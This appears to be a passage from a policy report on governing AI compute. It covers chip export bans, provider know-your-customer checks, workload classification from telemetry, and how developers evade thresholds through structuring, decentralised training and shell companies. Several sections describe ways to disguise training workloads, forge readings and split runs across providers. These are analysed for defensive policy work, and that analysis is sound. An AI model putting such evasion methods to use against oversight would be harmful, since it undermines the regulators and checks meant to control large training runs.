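The ban is better than doing nothing if a harmful buyer does more than 52 times as much damage as a harmless buyer does good. For the ban to be better than screening, the damage would have to be about 152 times the benefit, because the ban stops six more harmful buyers but also 911 more harmless ones. A ratio that high is easy to believe if the harm is a biological weapon, but if it is spam, the ban is a bad policy. The answer also depends on the share of harmful buyers. If 200 of the 1,000 were harmful, the ban would stop only about four harmless buyers for each harmful one.

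If the Chinese military can draw on whatever civilian companies have, as the argument about military-civil fusion holds, then few Chinese buyers can safely be counted as harmless. BIS does not estimate what share are harmless, and an estimate would be hard to produce.

### Why carbon is easier to tax upstream

A carbon tax can work well at the mine or the wellhead, even though the tax collector does not know who will burn the fuel. Burning 12 tonnes of carbon completely produces 44 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a tonne of coal that is 70 per cent carbon produces about 2.6 tonnes. That amount and its effect on the climate are the same whether a hospital or a casino burns the coal. Officials can measure exceptions, such as oil that ends up in plastic and power stations that capture their emissions, and give a refund.

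No such ratio connects computation to harm. Two companies could run 10²⁴ FLOP on identical chips, one to design a vaccine and the other a pathogen. Suppose each of the 20 harmful buyers in the invented country does $100 million of damage, an average of $2 million across all 1,000 buyers. A $2 million tax on each buyer would charge the 980 harmless buyers for damage they don't do, and the harmful ones for only 2 per cent of the damage they cause.

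Electricity is a closer comparison. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that an American power company can be liable if its badly maintained lines start a fire, but nobody would sue it over a customer's misuse of electricity. Ball uses this to argue against making AI developers liable for everything their customers do. The comparison fits chipmakers at least as well, since they know less about the eventual use than developers do.

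When a government worries about a rival's total computing power, chips are more like carbon, because each one adds to the total whoever uses it. According to Ball, even leading supporters of the export controls tend to accept that China will be able to build frontier models, but they hope to deny it the economy-wide benefits of using AI on a large scale. For that purpose, the number and speed of the chips are a good proxy, and the 931 harmless buyers are among the intended targets. Someone who wants only to prevent weapons development should count blocking those buyers as a drawback. People may disagree about whether the US thresholds are too broad because they disagree about what the thresholds are for.

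### The layers principle

Internet lawyers had a similar argument twenty years earlier. The internet also has layers, with content at the top, then applications, then several layers of software that move data, and cables and radio links at the bottom. *The Layers Principle* (Solum and Chung, 2004) argues that a regulator should address a problem at the layer where it occurs or, if that is impossible, cross as few layers as possible. In its view, the worst rules interfere with the physical network to address a problem with content.

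Solum and Chung's main example is a country that cuts its international cables to keep out pornography. The country also loses baseball scores and scholarly papers, and determined users still get pornography by satellite or an international phone call. They argue that rules which cross layers inevitably have both faults.

For AI chips, the first half of this prediction holds up well, since a sales ban meant to stop weapons design also stops vaccine design. The second half is weaker, because forbidden content can get through by many other routes on the internet, while a buyer of advanced chips has few other suppliers. Smuggling and small-scale uses leave gaps, but no alternative source of chips is open to everyone.

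Solum and Chung also had a reason for their principle that does not apply to a supply chain. Engineers designed the internet so that the lower layers carry data regardless of what it is for, which is why Tim Berners-Lee could invent the World Wide Web without anyone altering the network. CITP's *Layers*, a reply from a technology policy centre at Princeton, agrees that layering is essential to any well-designed general-purpose network. TSMC knows little about its customers' customers because of how the chip industry developed, not because anyone designed it that way, and asking TSMC to find out more does not break anyone's software.

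The argument does apply inside the chip. Like the internet, a chip runs any program regardless of its purpose. Solum and Chung would forbid rules that make one layer treat data differently based on information found only at another. A law requiring chips to detect and block forbidden workloads would be such a rule. An export threshold would not, even though it acts far from the harm, because a chipmaker can calculate the chip's score from its own data sheet.

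The principle is a strong presumption that allows exceptions. A regulator needs a compelling reason to cross layers, such as a serious threat to national defence. The regulator must also consider alternatives at the right layer, and cannot dismiss them merely because they cost more or work less well. By this test, the United States has a much weaker case for restricting chip sales at home than for restricting exports, because it can license a developer in San Francisco instead but has no power to license one in Shenzhen.

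### Blindness as protection

Chipmakers' ignorance of how their chips are used also helps protect privacy. Nvidia can calculate a chip's score and check a buyer's ownership without reading anyone's prompts, training data or model weights. A government that controls only sales therefore collects information about shipments from a few large firms and gains no new power to watch what people do with computers. Sastry and colleagues list threats to personal privacy and leaks of commercial secrets among the main risks of governing compute, and they recommend excluding small-scale computing. Controls on the sale of data-centre chips already mostly exclude it.

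Making chips detect how they are used could be dangerous. Ball considers a chip that inspects its own computations for malicious use, which would relieve developers of having to monitor their users. Ball concludes that if the government required this, it would at the very least put a security flaw in every advanced AI chip, and at worst create a back door for surveillance of all the computing done on them. American law already requires similar access to phone networks so that the police can tap calls, and Ball notes that this access helped Chinese hackers get into the networks.

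The privacy argument is strongest for people who can still buy chips. It doesn't help the harmless buyers whom a ban shuts out, many of whom would probably accept some monitoring in exchange for access. A control that doesn't collect information about users may also start to do so later. Ball describes how, in about two years, US controls grew from a narrow set of products for China into an attempt to regulate large data centres around the world, as officials pursued chips that had moved. Each time a proxy fails, officials have a reason to ask for more information about the user.

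## What can compute providers see of their customers and workloads?

A compute provider can limit how much a customer uses and cut off the customer's access at any time. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) bases much of its case for regulating providers on this power. An exporter cannot take back a chip it has sold, or stop the new owner from combining it with chips from other sellers. A government could let a foreign university rent fifty chips but not fifty thousand. If the university bought fifty chips instead, the government would have to worry about where they ended up.

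### Four roles for providers

Heim and colleagues think providers could do four jobs for a regulator. As securers, they would protect the models and data on their machines from theft. As record keepers, they would record who their customers are and how much compute each uses. As verifiers, they would check that customers are who they claim to be and are running the kind of workload they declared. As enforcers, they would limit or cut off customers who break the rules.

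Suppose a law makes developers notify the government before a very large training run. A provider that only keeps records does nothing until an investigator asks for them. A provider acting as a verifier compares the customer's usage with what the customer declared, and may notice an undeclared run. A provider acting as an enforcer withholds the chips until the customer proves it has notified the government. Enforcement gives the government the most control, but it also lets a provider halt a run worth tens of millions of dollars on a mistaken suspicion.

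Security is a different job because the threat usually comes from outsiders. A thief who copies a finished model doesn't have to train one, so no check on training would catch the theft. Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that careful providers and customers could stop most opportunistic attackers, but almost certainly not hackers working for a state.

### What providers already record

Heim and colleagues used interviews and published privacy policies to work out what providers collect for their own purposes, such as billing and maintenance.

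| Information | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Could a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Legal name, bank account, tax number, IP address | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly, if at all |
| Cluster | Power draw, traffic between servers | Yes | By altering the workload, probably at a cost in speed |
| Inside each server | How busy each chip's cores and memory are | Some do | By altering the workload, probably at a cost in speed |
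| Content | Code, training data, settings | No | |

The billing data are the hardest to fake, and a provider can use them to calculate an upper limit on a customer's computation. A customer who rents 10,000 H100s for 30 days can perform at most 2.6 × 10²⁵ sixteen-bit FLOP, so those chips cannot have completed a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in that month. (An H100 works twice as fast in eight-bit arithmetic, which would double the limit without changing the conclusion.) At a more realistic 40 per cent of peak speed, the total is about 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

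Heim and colleagues call this kind of estimate compute accounting. It gives an upper bound on the size of a training run, but it cannot show whether the customer trained one large model, trained ten small ones or ran a model to answer questions from the public. Readings from the chips give a more accurate figure for the computation done. Even an exact total can overstate the size of a model's training run, because developers also run experiments. Egan and Heim put the total at two to four times the compute of the training run. A customer whose account reaches 10²⁶ FLOP may therefore have trained a model with only a quarter to a half of that.

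### Checking who the customer is

Egan and Heim's KYC scheme adapts banks' anti-money-laundering rules. It would apply only to customers above a compute threshold, which they suggested initially setting at the level of models such as GPT-4. The provider would have to establish each customer's legal status, directors and beneficial owners (anyone who owns at least a quarter of the company or exercises substantial control over it). It would check these details against government registries and ask broadly what the compute was for. It would also report customers who fit a government-defined high-risk profile, for example because the source of their money was unclear.

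A front company could deceive a provider, as Sophgo allegedly deceived TSMC. TSMC could not recall the dies once Huawei had them, but a provider that discovers the deception can cut off the customer's access to the chips the same day. The customer would keep only the models it had already trained and copied elsewhere.

Since a customer can add chips or extend a contract, Egan and Heim want providers to keep counting chip-hours and set warnings at, for instance, 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access. With a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, a customer training on 30,000 H100s at 40 per cent of peak speed would trigger the warnings on about days 48 and 77. The provider would then have about 19 days after the second warning to finish its checks. If the customer used 100,000 H100s, the provider would have about six days.

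The warnings are therefore weakest for the biggest customers, unless the provider has checked those customers beforehand. Egan and Heim expect that providers usually could, because orders this large go through a sales team, chips are scarce enough that customers must ask in advance, and most customers will use either far less than the threshold or clearly more. The warnings are mainly for the few customers near the threshold. They would not catch structuring, in which a customer splits a large job into parts that each stay below the threshold, unless providers shared information.

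The history of banking suggests that providers will also need supervision. According to Egan and Heim, US regulators did not enforce reporting under the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 fine for the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp increase in reports but also made customers more evasive.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a broader rule that would require American providers to identify all their foreign customers, however little compute they used. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, lists the rule as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025. President Trump revoked part of the proposal's legal basis, Executive Order 14110, in January 2025. The proposal also relies on a 2021 order about cyberattacks, as the law firm Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed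 Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* explains.

### Telling training from other work

A customer can lie about its purpose, but a provider can check part of what it says through workload classification, which infers the kind of computation running from power use, network traffic and similar data. This works because training and inference use chips differently. In each training step, the chips run data forward through the model, work backward to find how each weight contributed to the error, and then update the weights. Inference needs only the forward pass. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a passage of text takes roughly three times as much as processing it.

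Heim and colleagues describe how a provider might set this up:

1. List the hardware configurations it offers that could train a frontier model efficiently. There may be only a few.
2. Run known workloads on each one and record the data.
3. Use these recordings to set simple thresholds or train a classifier.
4. Verify the identity of anyone who wants to use such a configuration, and ask what they will run on it.
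5. Compare the classifier's results with the answer, and investigate if they disagree or the classifier is unsure.

In 2024, a frontier training run was expected to involve tens of thousands of chips, running at a fairly constant rate and exchanging data in regular patterns, with little external traffic. These signs were also expected to change as algorithms changed. Reinforcement learning already makes training harder to distinguish from inference, because the model learns from answers that it generates itself, and generating them is inference.

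The most frequently quoted accuracy figure for workload classification, 95 per cent, comes from *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (Weiss, McDonald and colleagues, 2022), which tested how well classifiers could tell which neural network a job was training. The classifiers used seven readings from each chip, including its power draw, temperature and memory use. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes the data, which cover 3,430 jobs on Nvidia V100 chips at an MIT computing centre. The jobs used ten families of neural network for images, language and graphs, which the researchers divided into 26 classes. Ansari describes the 95 per cent as accuracy in identifying AI training, but the experiment did not test that, because every job in the data was AI training.

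The classifiers never had to distinguish training from inference or from a weather simulation, and nobody had tried to disguise the jobs. Many jobs ran on several chips, and Weiss and colleagues seem to have divided the data by chip rather than by job, so the training data could have included near-copies of the test cases, making the test easier. Heim and colleagues add that the researchers ran most of the jobs themselves, with more uniform software than a provider would encounter. They also say that even a 5 per cent error rate might be too high if each mistake meant reporting a customer to the government.

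*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) provides better evidence on whether providers can tell that a chip is training an AI model, which is the question regulators care about. Rahman and Tajdari took nine built-in readings once a second during about 1,400 runs of training, inference and non-AI work on nine Nvidia chip models. Their classifier was right 98.2 per cent of the time. On chip models it had not been trained on, it was at least 99.4 per cent accurate for undisguised work.

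Ansari noted in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested classifiers against users who disguise their work. Rahman and Tajdari did so two months later, with 20 families of disguise. They repeatedly left one family out of the classifier's training and then tested the classifier on that family. On average, it detected 92 per cent of the disguised training. It did worst, at 43 to 87 per cent, against disguises by an evader who had studied how an earlier version worked. It detected at least 99.6 per cent of disguised training spread over several chips. This is encouraging because large runs always use many chips, but the largest machines in the test had only eight, while a frontier cluster has tens of thousands.

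False alarms may be a bigger practical problem. The classifier mistook other work for training about 3 per cent of the time. A provider might have 500 large jobs, ten of which are undeclared training. If the error rates for short recordings held for whole jobs, it would get about ten correct alarms and fifteen false ones. The provider could manage fifteen false alarms if each led to a phone call, but not if each automatically cut off a customer. It could reduce false alarms by waiting for several alarms in a row before acting, since a large training run lasts for weeks.

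Disguising a workload also takes extra compute. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured four disguises on a single H200, a successor to the H100, and found that they slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. A disguised run would therefore need about 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chip-hours as an open one. A customer who fooled the classifier this way would show more usage in the billing records, and might cross a KYC threshold sooner.

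### What remains hidden

A provider can use classification to detect that a customer is training a model, but not to learn what the model is for. If a vaccine designer and a pathogen designer used the same software and the same amount of compute, their power draw and network traffic could be almost identical. The provider would have to rely mostly on the customers' own statements, which Egan and Heim accept are hard to verify.

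The records also don't show what data a model was trained on or what it can do. The amount of compute is a rough guide to a model's general ability but a poor guide to specialised dangers. Egan and Heim accept that their scheme would miss small models that raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons, because a threshold low enough to catch them would cover far too many harmless customers.

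Confidential computing might let a customer prove more without handing over its code. Some processors, including the H100, can run a program in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that even the machine's owner cannot see into. The chip can then produce an attestation, a cryptographically signed statement about what it ran. A developer might use one to prove to a provider or regulator that a model got a particular result on a particular safety test, while keeping the model secret.

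In 2024, Heim and colleagues described such uses as promising but not yet proven in practice. One method they cite for verifying training data still required the developer to share sensitive data with the verifier. It is also harder to prove that a model never learned from a certain dataset than to prove that it did, because the developer would need attestations for the whole of its training. Any missing stage could have included that dataset. Billing records could help the provider find such gaps. If a customer paid for enough chip-hours to do 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP but its attestations covered only half of that, the provider could ask about the rest.

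Confidential computing can also make a provider's job harder. Providers sell it because it stops them from looking at customers' data. If a regulator wants attestations, it will probably have to require them, because a customer with something to hide can otherwise use the technology to keep its data secret without proving anything.

### The privacy objections

Supporters of provider oversight argue that it need not intrude much, because it would concern a few large companies and mostly use records that providers already keep. European data protection law is also much stricter about information on individuals than on companies. Rahman and Tajdari call their readings "content-agnostic" because the classifier never accesses a customer's data or model.

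That description is accurate, but secrets can still be inferred from the readings. Weiss and colleagues used much the same kind of data to work out which network a job was training. Their result is weak evidence that providers can detect training, but fairly good evidence that power and memory readings can reveal a model's design. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that recovered a network's structure and weights from chips' physical signals. A frontier developer has good reason to care who receives such readings, especially if the provider is also a competitor, as Google is to Anthropic.

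Governments might also use the records for other purposes. Heim and colleagues point out that in 2022 the US government used surveillance powers to make Microsoft give it access to more than 40,000 accounts, and that Chinese law obliges companies to assist the country's intelligence services. Foreign customers may doubt that a US oversight scheme would stay limited to AI safety, and some could move to providers elsewhere. European courts have already struck down two agreements on transferring personal data to the United States because they didn't protect Europeans' privacy well enough.

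These objections are strongest against the Commerce Department's proposal, which would require identity documents from small foreign customers who could not train a frontier model. Egan and Heim's scheme avoids most of this problem by starting at a high threshold. Heim and colleagues would reduce the exposure further by having providers keep the detailed records themselves and report to the government only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. The risk to trade secrets is harder to avoid because it falls on the large developers that the scheme is meant to cover.

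### When the developer is its own provider

All of this works best when the provider and the developer are separate companies, but often they are part of the same one. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic, the two big renters, had a little under half of the compute that Epoch AI attributed to five leading laboratories. The rest belonged to Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, whose parent companies run large data centres of their own.

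Know-your-customer (KYC) checks add little when a developer supplies its own compute. The government already knows who Google is but lacks an independent record of what Google's chips are doing. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to a company's internal use, but they recognise that a developer and its in-house provider have a strong incentive to collude on false reports. Close partners may have the same incentive, and the US Federal Trade Commission began an inquiry into such partnerships in January 2024. The suggested remedies are rewards for whistleblowers, direct inspections and rules like those for corporations that own banks.

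A company that controls its own machines can also forge the readings a classifier relies on, or replay old ones. Rahman and Tajdari assume that nobody has done so. This is reasonable when the customer rents, because the provider takes the readings, but a company that owns its machines would be reporting on itself. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore clamped a probe around the power cable of an H200. They could distinguish training, inference and non-AI work from the current alone with 97 per cent accuracy, even for AI models that were new to the classifier. An inspector who owned the probe would not have to trust the company's software, but would need access to the building and probably a continuing presence there.

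*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used a similar probe to check directly whether a chip was running the work a company had declared. The detector was trained only on the declared work and flagged anything that looked different. On one H200, it flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second recordings that contained hidden training, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 20,000 chips monitored separately would produce about 2,300 false alarms an hour, so an inspector would have to combine the signals from many chips. The experiment also used a tiny model, with 168 million weights.

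The method depends on an honest recording of the declared work, which the inspector has to make on the company's own chips. Kimpson found that if the company secretly trains a model during that recording, the detector can learn to accept training as normal. It then misses the hidden work later and gives no sign that anything is wrong.

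## How do users get around controls on compute providers?

A check by a compute provider works only on customers who stay with that provider and use enough compute to trigger it. Customers can avoid it by going to another provider, renting in another country, buying chips and running them privately, or renting through a shell company. They can also split their work into parts too small to report (structuring), and new training methods are making this easier.

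### Going elsewhere

Each provider knows only what it has sold, so a customer refused by one can go to another, or rent part of what it needs from each. In June 2026 the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) wrote that American providers had no binding duty to verify their customers or tell the government about them, though they probably know something about the largest ones.

If one country imposes such a duty, customers can rent in another, so Heim and colleagues say that their scheme will succeed only if many countries adopt it. Foreign data centres could also try to escape American rules by changing suppliers. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, warns that the cost of vetting customers might push some of these data centres towards Chinese chips. This is a bigger risk for later years than for now, because China has very few AI chips to spare for export,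 as Tan notes.

Users can avoid compute providers by buying chips and running them on their own premises, but they have to pay for the chips up front, and the seller has a record of the sale. A customer can also use a shell company to stay with the same provider under another name. Checks on beneficial owners are supposed to catch this, but they depend on company registries that may be incomplete or out of date. A determined customer could use several companies to rent from several providers in different countries.

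### Fifty-eight small runs

BLOOM, an open language model that an international group of researchers released in 2022, took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Ansari cites a game-theoretic study by RAND, an American research institute, in which a developer hides a run of that size as many smaller ones:

5.8 × 10²³ FLOP ÷ 10²² FLOP per run = 58 runs

At 40 per cent of peak speed, 290 H100s would finish each of these runs in about a day. A rule that applied only above 10²² FLOP would not cover any of the 58 runs. BLOOM would not need splitting under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 17 times the compute used for the whole run.

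Fifty-eight unconnected jobs would produce 58 weak models, so the jobs have to build on one another. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, describe two ways to do this. In sequential structuring, each job uses a different account or provider and continues from the partly trained weights that the previous job saved. In parallel structuring, the jobs run at the same time on different data and regularly combine what they have learned.

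Sequential structuring adds almost no communication and barely affects quality, because the chips do the same computation in the same order. But it can be slow. The 58 parts would take a tolerable 58 days on 290 chips, but a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 27 years on the same number. Finishing that run in about three months takes some 30,000 chips at once, as in the earlier example, and a provider can hardly overlook a customer of that size. A developer who wants to hide a very large run therefore has to split it in parallel as well.

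Splitting a training run across providers doesn't necessarily change the developer's legal duties, because the EU threshold counts all the compute used to train a model. But each provider sees only its own part of the run.

### Training that rarely synchronises

Parallel structuring used to be impractical because chips often exchange updates several times a second during training, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains. For a model with 72 billion parameters (weights), one full update in 16-bit numbers is about 145 gigabytes, which would take more than three hours to send over a 100-megabit-per-second internet connection.

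In low-communication training, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites average their changes. If they average every 50 steps instead of after every step, they send a fiftieth as much data. They also compress what they send. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that such methods often reduce communication by a factor of up to 500.

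Kryś and colleagues distinguish two uses of these methods. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates several distant sites. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 this way, and Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites. Sites that large are easy to find, so splitting a run this way does little to hide it. In decentralised training, many people contribute computers and nobody is in overall charge, so there may be no one a regulator can order to stop.

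INTELLECT-1, a decentralised training run from 2024, synchronised every 38 minutes and produced a model with 10 billion parameters. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin et al., 2026) describes a much larger run that anyone could join. The table compares these runs with two conventional ones. The compute figures for INTELLECT-1 and Pluralis-8B use a standard approximation of six FLOP per parameter for each token (a fragment of text) in the training data.

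| Run | Hardware | Parameters (billions) | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Computers linked over the internet | 10 | 6 × 10²² |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | Mostly consumer chips, linked over the internet | 8.6 | 2.6 × 10²² |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | Computers linked over the internet | 72.7 | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Marin 535B-A23B (2026) | 11 racks of Nvidia GB200 chips | 535 (23 active at a time) | 2.7 × 10²⁴ (planned) |
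| GPT-5 (2025) | Data centres | Not public | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (estimate) |

Covenant-72B's computers spent 94.5 per cent of their time computing, so slow connections caused little delay. The model performed about as well as Llama-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023. But training GPT-5 took nearly 140 times as much compute as training Covenant-72B, and newer frontier models may have taken more.

Even a large group of volunteers may supply little computing power. In the Pluralis-8B run, according to *Agora* (2026), 330 contributors' machines took part over 40 days, and the model learned almost as well as one trained in the usual way. Yet about 19 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed could have done the same computation in the same time. Folding@Home, a volunteer project for simulating proteins, had 280,000 graphics chips at its peak, but their combined theoretical speed was of the same order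 as that of about a thousand H100s.

A modest cluster of 792 chips could do as much computation as the whole Covenant-72B run in about 16 days, at the rate planned for the largest run by the open-research project Marin. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) says that Marin's run began in August and was planned to take about three months. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) describes the 11 racks that hold the chips.

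### What splitting costs

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) estimates how efficiently a developer could train large models across many small, unregistered sites with ordinary internet connections. Infrequent synchronisation wastes 2 to 10 per cent of the computation, and compression wastes about 1 per cent. The biggest loss usually comes from averaging copies of the model that have trained on different data. The copies drift apart, and combining them discards some of what each has learned. In Rahman's scenarios, this leaves the developer with 15 to 90 per cent of the benefit of the computation. Small sites also have little memory, so the developer has to train a smaller model on more data than would be ideal.

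Rahman tests these losses against three thresholds. One comes from a treaty that Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025, which would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The last column gives the size of a well-planned run in a single cluster that would produce an equally good model.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Source | Hardware cost of evading it | Equivalent ordinary run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Proposed treaty | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
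| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

Rahman concludes that distributed training can evade every existing or proposed threshold, which is right if training is measured only in FLOP. But a developer who spent $3.8 billion to evade the Californian law would get a model no better than one from an ordinary run of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which the law does not cover. For the EU threshold, the cheapest set-up Rahman lists that matches an ordinary run above 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $440 million. Only the treaty's threshold is cheap to evade in a way that defeats its purpose.

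Rahman thinks the quality adjustment is too harsh on moderately small models, because developers often train a smaller model for longer to make it cheaper to run. This is a reasonable defence of the EU figure, but not of the Californian one, where the model would train on about 50 times the ideal amount of data for its size.

The amount of hardware an evader needs also depends on how long the run can take. Rahman allows about two years, assuming that a treaty has slowed AI progress. At today's pace, the same method gives a limit of about four and a half months, because a longer run would fall behind one that started later with better chips and software. To finish the same computation in that time, an evader would need more than five times as much hardware, plus more to offset the extra losses from using more sites.

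These estimates also go far beyond the experiments behind them. Rahman's main efficiency figures come from models with at most 16 billion parameters, trained using at most 16 copies, whereas the largest scenarios have thousands of sites. Covenant-72B did better than some of Rahman's original assumptions, so some of the errors may make evasion look harder than it is.

### Adding the parts up again

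If providers pooled their records, someone could add up the parts of a training run split between them. Seferis and Fist propose that providers report large jobs to a central body, using customer identifiers instead of names. A job would count as possible training if its total compute, its speed or the bandwidth between its servers passed a set limit. For a legal threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, they suggest a compute limit of 10²⁴, so that the reports include the parts of a split run. The central body would then add up each customer's jobs over every period of time, including jobs that ran in parallel and exchanged a lot of data. If the total was too high, somebody would investigate. Disguising the jobs would not lower the total, because it only adds computation.

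Pooling records works against a known customer who moves between providers. But if 58 shell companies each run one part of the work, they appear in the records as 58 small customers unless KYC checks reveal a common owner.

Reporting to a central body also conflicts with Heim and colleagues' privacy safeguard, under which providers report only suspicious customers. If a user splits up a run to evade controls, a provider may see nothing suspicious in the part it handles. To detect such runs, the central body has to receive reports on innocent-looking jobs, most of which really are innocent.

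Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten providers can support frontier training, and admit that their method could fail if parallel jobs needed very little communication with each other. They thought this unlikely, partly because the decentralised experiments they knew of had trained models with at most a billion parameters. Covenant-72B, a much larger model trained this way, has weakened that argument, though it still used far less compute than frontier models.

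They also expect regular exchanges of data between sites to reveal a structured run. Rahman disagrees, because an ordinary household connection can carry the traffic and encryption hides its content. The disagreement is partly about who can monitor the traffic. A provider can measure all the data entering and leaving a customer's rented servers and ask why a training job is sending updates elsewhere, but nobody can monitor chips in a private building this way.

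### Rules like those for banks

The word "structuring" comes from finance. American banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000, and some customers split their deposits to stay below that amount. US law makes it a crime to do this to avoid a report, even if the money was earned legally. A compute law could likewise prohibit splitting a training run to avoid a threshold, which would let prosecutors act without proving that the model was dangerous.

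Splitting a training run is harder than splitting a bank deposit. A hundred small deposits are worth as much as one large one and can be made independently. The parts of a training run have to pass on weights or exchange updates, which leaves evidence, and running them in parallel usually makes the model worse.

Ansari suggests an approach to customers who switch to foreign providers, modelled on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets common standards against money laundering. Governments write the standards into law, and banks carry out the checks. The FATF also publishes lists of countries with weak controls, which makes banks elsewhere more cautious about dealing with them. Under common KYC rules for compute, a customer who moved from an American provider to a Malaysian one would face similar questions.

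The FATF model works only if governments cooperate. Tan expects countries that host data centres to object if Washington imposes the rules, since they would lose revenue and some control over what happens in their territory. Heim and colleagues also say an international scheme has to address other governments' concerns about privacy and competition. Someone would also have to enforce any common rules, and Tan cites findings by Congress's audit office that BIS is already overstretched by controls on physical chips.

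### Registering smaller clusters

Governments could also require owners to register clusters above a certain size, including on-premises ones. Which clusters this would cover depends on the threshold. The 2023 US executive order set its threshold at 10²⁰ operations a second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, and applied it only to clusters with fast networks. The treaty that Scher and colleagues proposed would require registration above 16 H100-equivalents. Marin's 792 chips, equivalent to about 1,800 H100s, would be far below the first threshold but more than 100 times the second.

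*Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, by MIRI, a research institute that works on the risks of advanced AI, acknowledges "a sort of loophole" in the treaty's definition. A developer could train across many sites that are each too small to have to register. This would arguably still break the treaty, because the definition includes chips "networked to perform workloads together", but finding the sites is a harder problem.

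Rahman recommends limiting memory as well as speed. A site needs enough memory for its part of the model, and older chips often have a lot of memory for their speed, so a limit on speed alone still allows fairly large models. Rahman also recommends a chip registry, inspections and rewards for whistleblowers. A registry is particularly useful against structuring because splitting wastes computation, so the evader has to obtain more chips without anyone noticing. Capping internet speeds would be much less practical because it would also affect ordinary households.

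A limit of sixteen H100s is low enough that many companies and university departments could reach it, since the chips cost about $400,000 at the prices Rahman uses. Requiring all of them to register may make sense under a treaty that bans large training runs, but it would be a heavy burden under a law meant to make a few frontier developers publish safety plans.

### When a small cluster is enough

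Market fragmentation matters little for the largest training runs. A developer who needs tens of thousands of chips at once can rent them from only a few companies, and those companies can share information. Decentralised runs have so far used less than a hundredth of the compute that frontier models need. For frontier models, they don't support the argument of Milton Mueller, a sceptic cited by Ansari, who calls AI compute "just distributed computing" and says that governing it would require unrealistic control over computing in general. Kryś and colleagues add that large companies can adopt any improvement in distributed training themselves and will still have more chips.

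The argument is much weaker for models a little behind the frontier. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. If that continues, a model as capable as GPT-5 would need about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, slightly less than Marin's planned run. Hundreds of chips would be enough, and many more providers could supply them.

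Tan considers a Shanghai company that rents 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and judges that these are enough to fine-tune a frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train one. The claim about training looks overstated. At the rate planned for Marin's chips, which are from the same generation, 2,300 chips could do about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, nearly half the estimate for GPT-5.

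Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute of the original training. One per cent of Marin's run would take less than a day on the same chips. Rahman also thinks fine-tuning is easier to spread across sites. A developer who starts from a model with public weights can therefore choose among many providers, or use their own machines, without coming near any threshold designed for frontier training.

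A related loophole is to enlarge a trained model instead of training a large one from scratch. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes experiments in which researchers trained a small model, enlarged it and continued training. The enlarged model performed as well as one trained from scratch with about twice the compute. If a law counts the compute for each stage separately, both stages can fall below a threshold that their total exceeds.

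Inference is even easier to spread out, because one request to a model usually doesn't depend on another. A user can divide requests among a hundred accounts without synchronising them or losing quality. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that know-your-customer (KYC) checks for training deal with large customers who book chips for long periods, whereas checks for inference would have to deal with huge numbers of small, often automated requests. The EU and US compute thresholds impose no duties on inference, even though a model can sometimes make up for less training by using more computation on each answer.

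Providers still have some influence over large-scale inference. Kryś and colleagues note that even when a model's weights are public, serving many users takes specialised chips that most people cannot afford and that are usually in data centres. A provider can refuse to host a service of that size.

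## Can mechanisms built into chips give both reach and context?

Neither chipmakers nor compute providers can keep track of chips that an owner runs privately. Hardware-enabled mechanisms might fill that gap. These are features of a chip or its firmware that report on, limit or prove something about the chip's use. As with a sales control, a government would have to regulate only Nvidia and a few other designers, but the feature would keep working in whichever data centre housed the chip.

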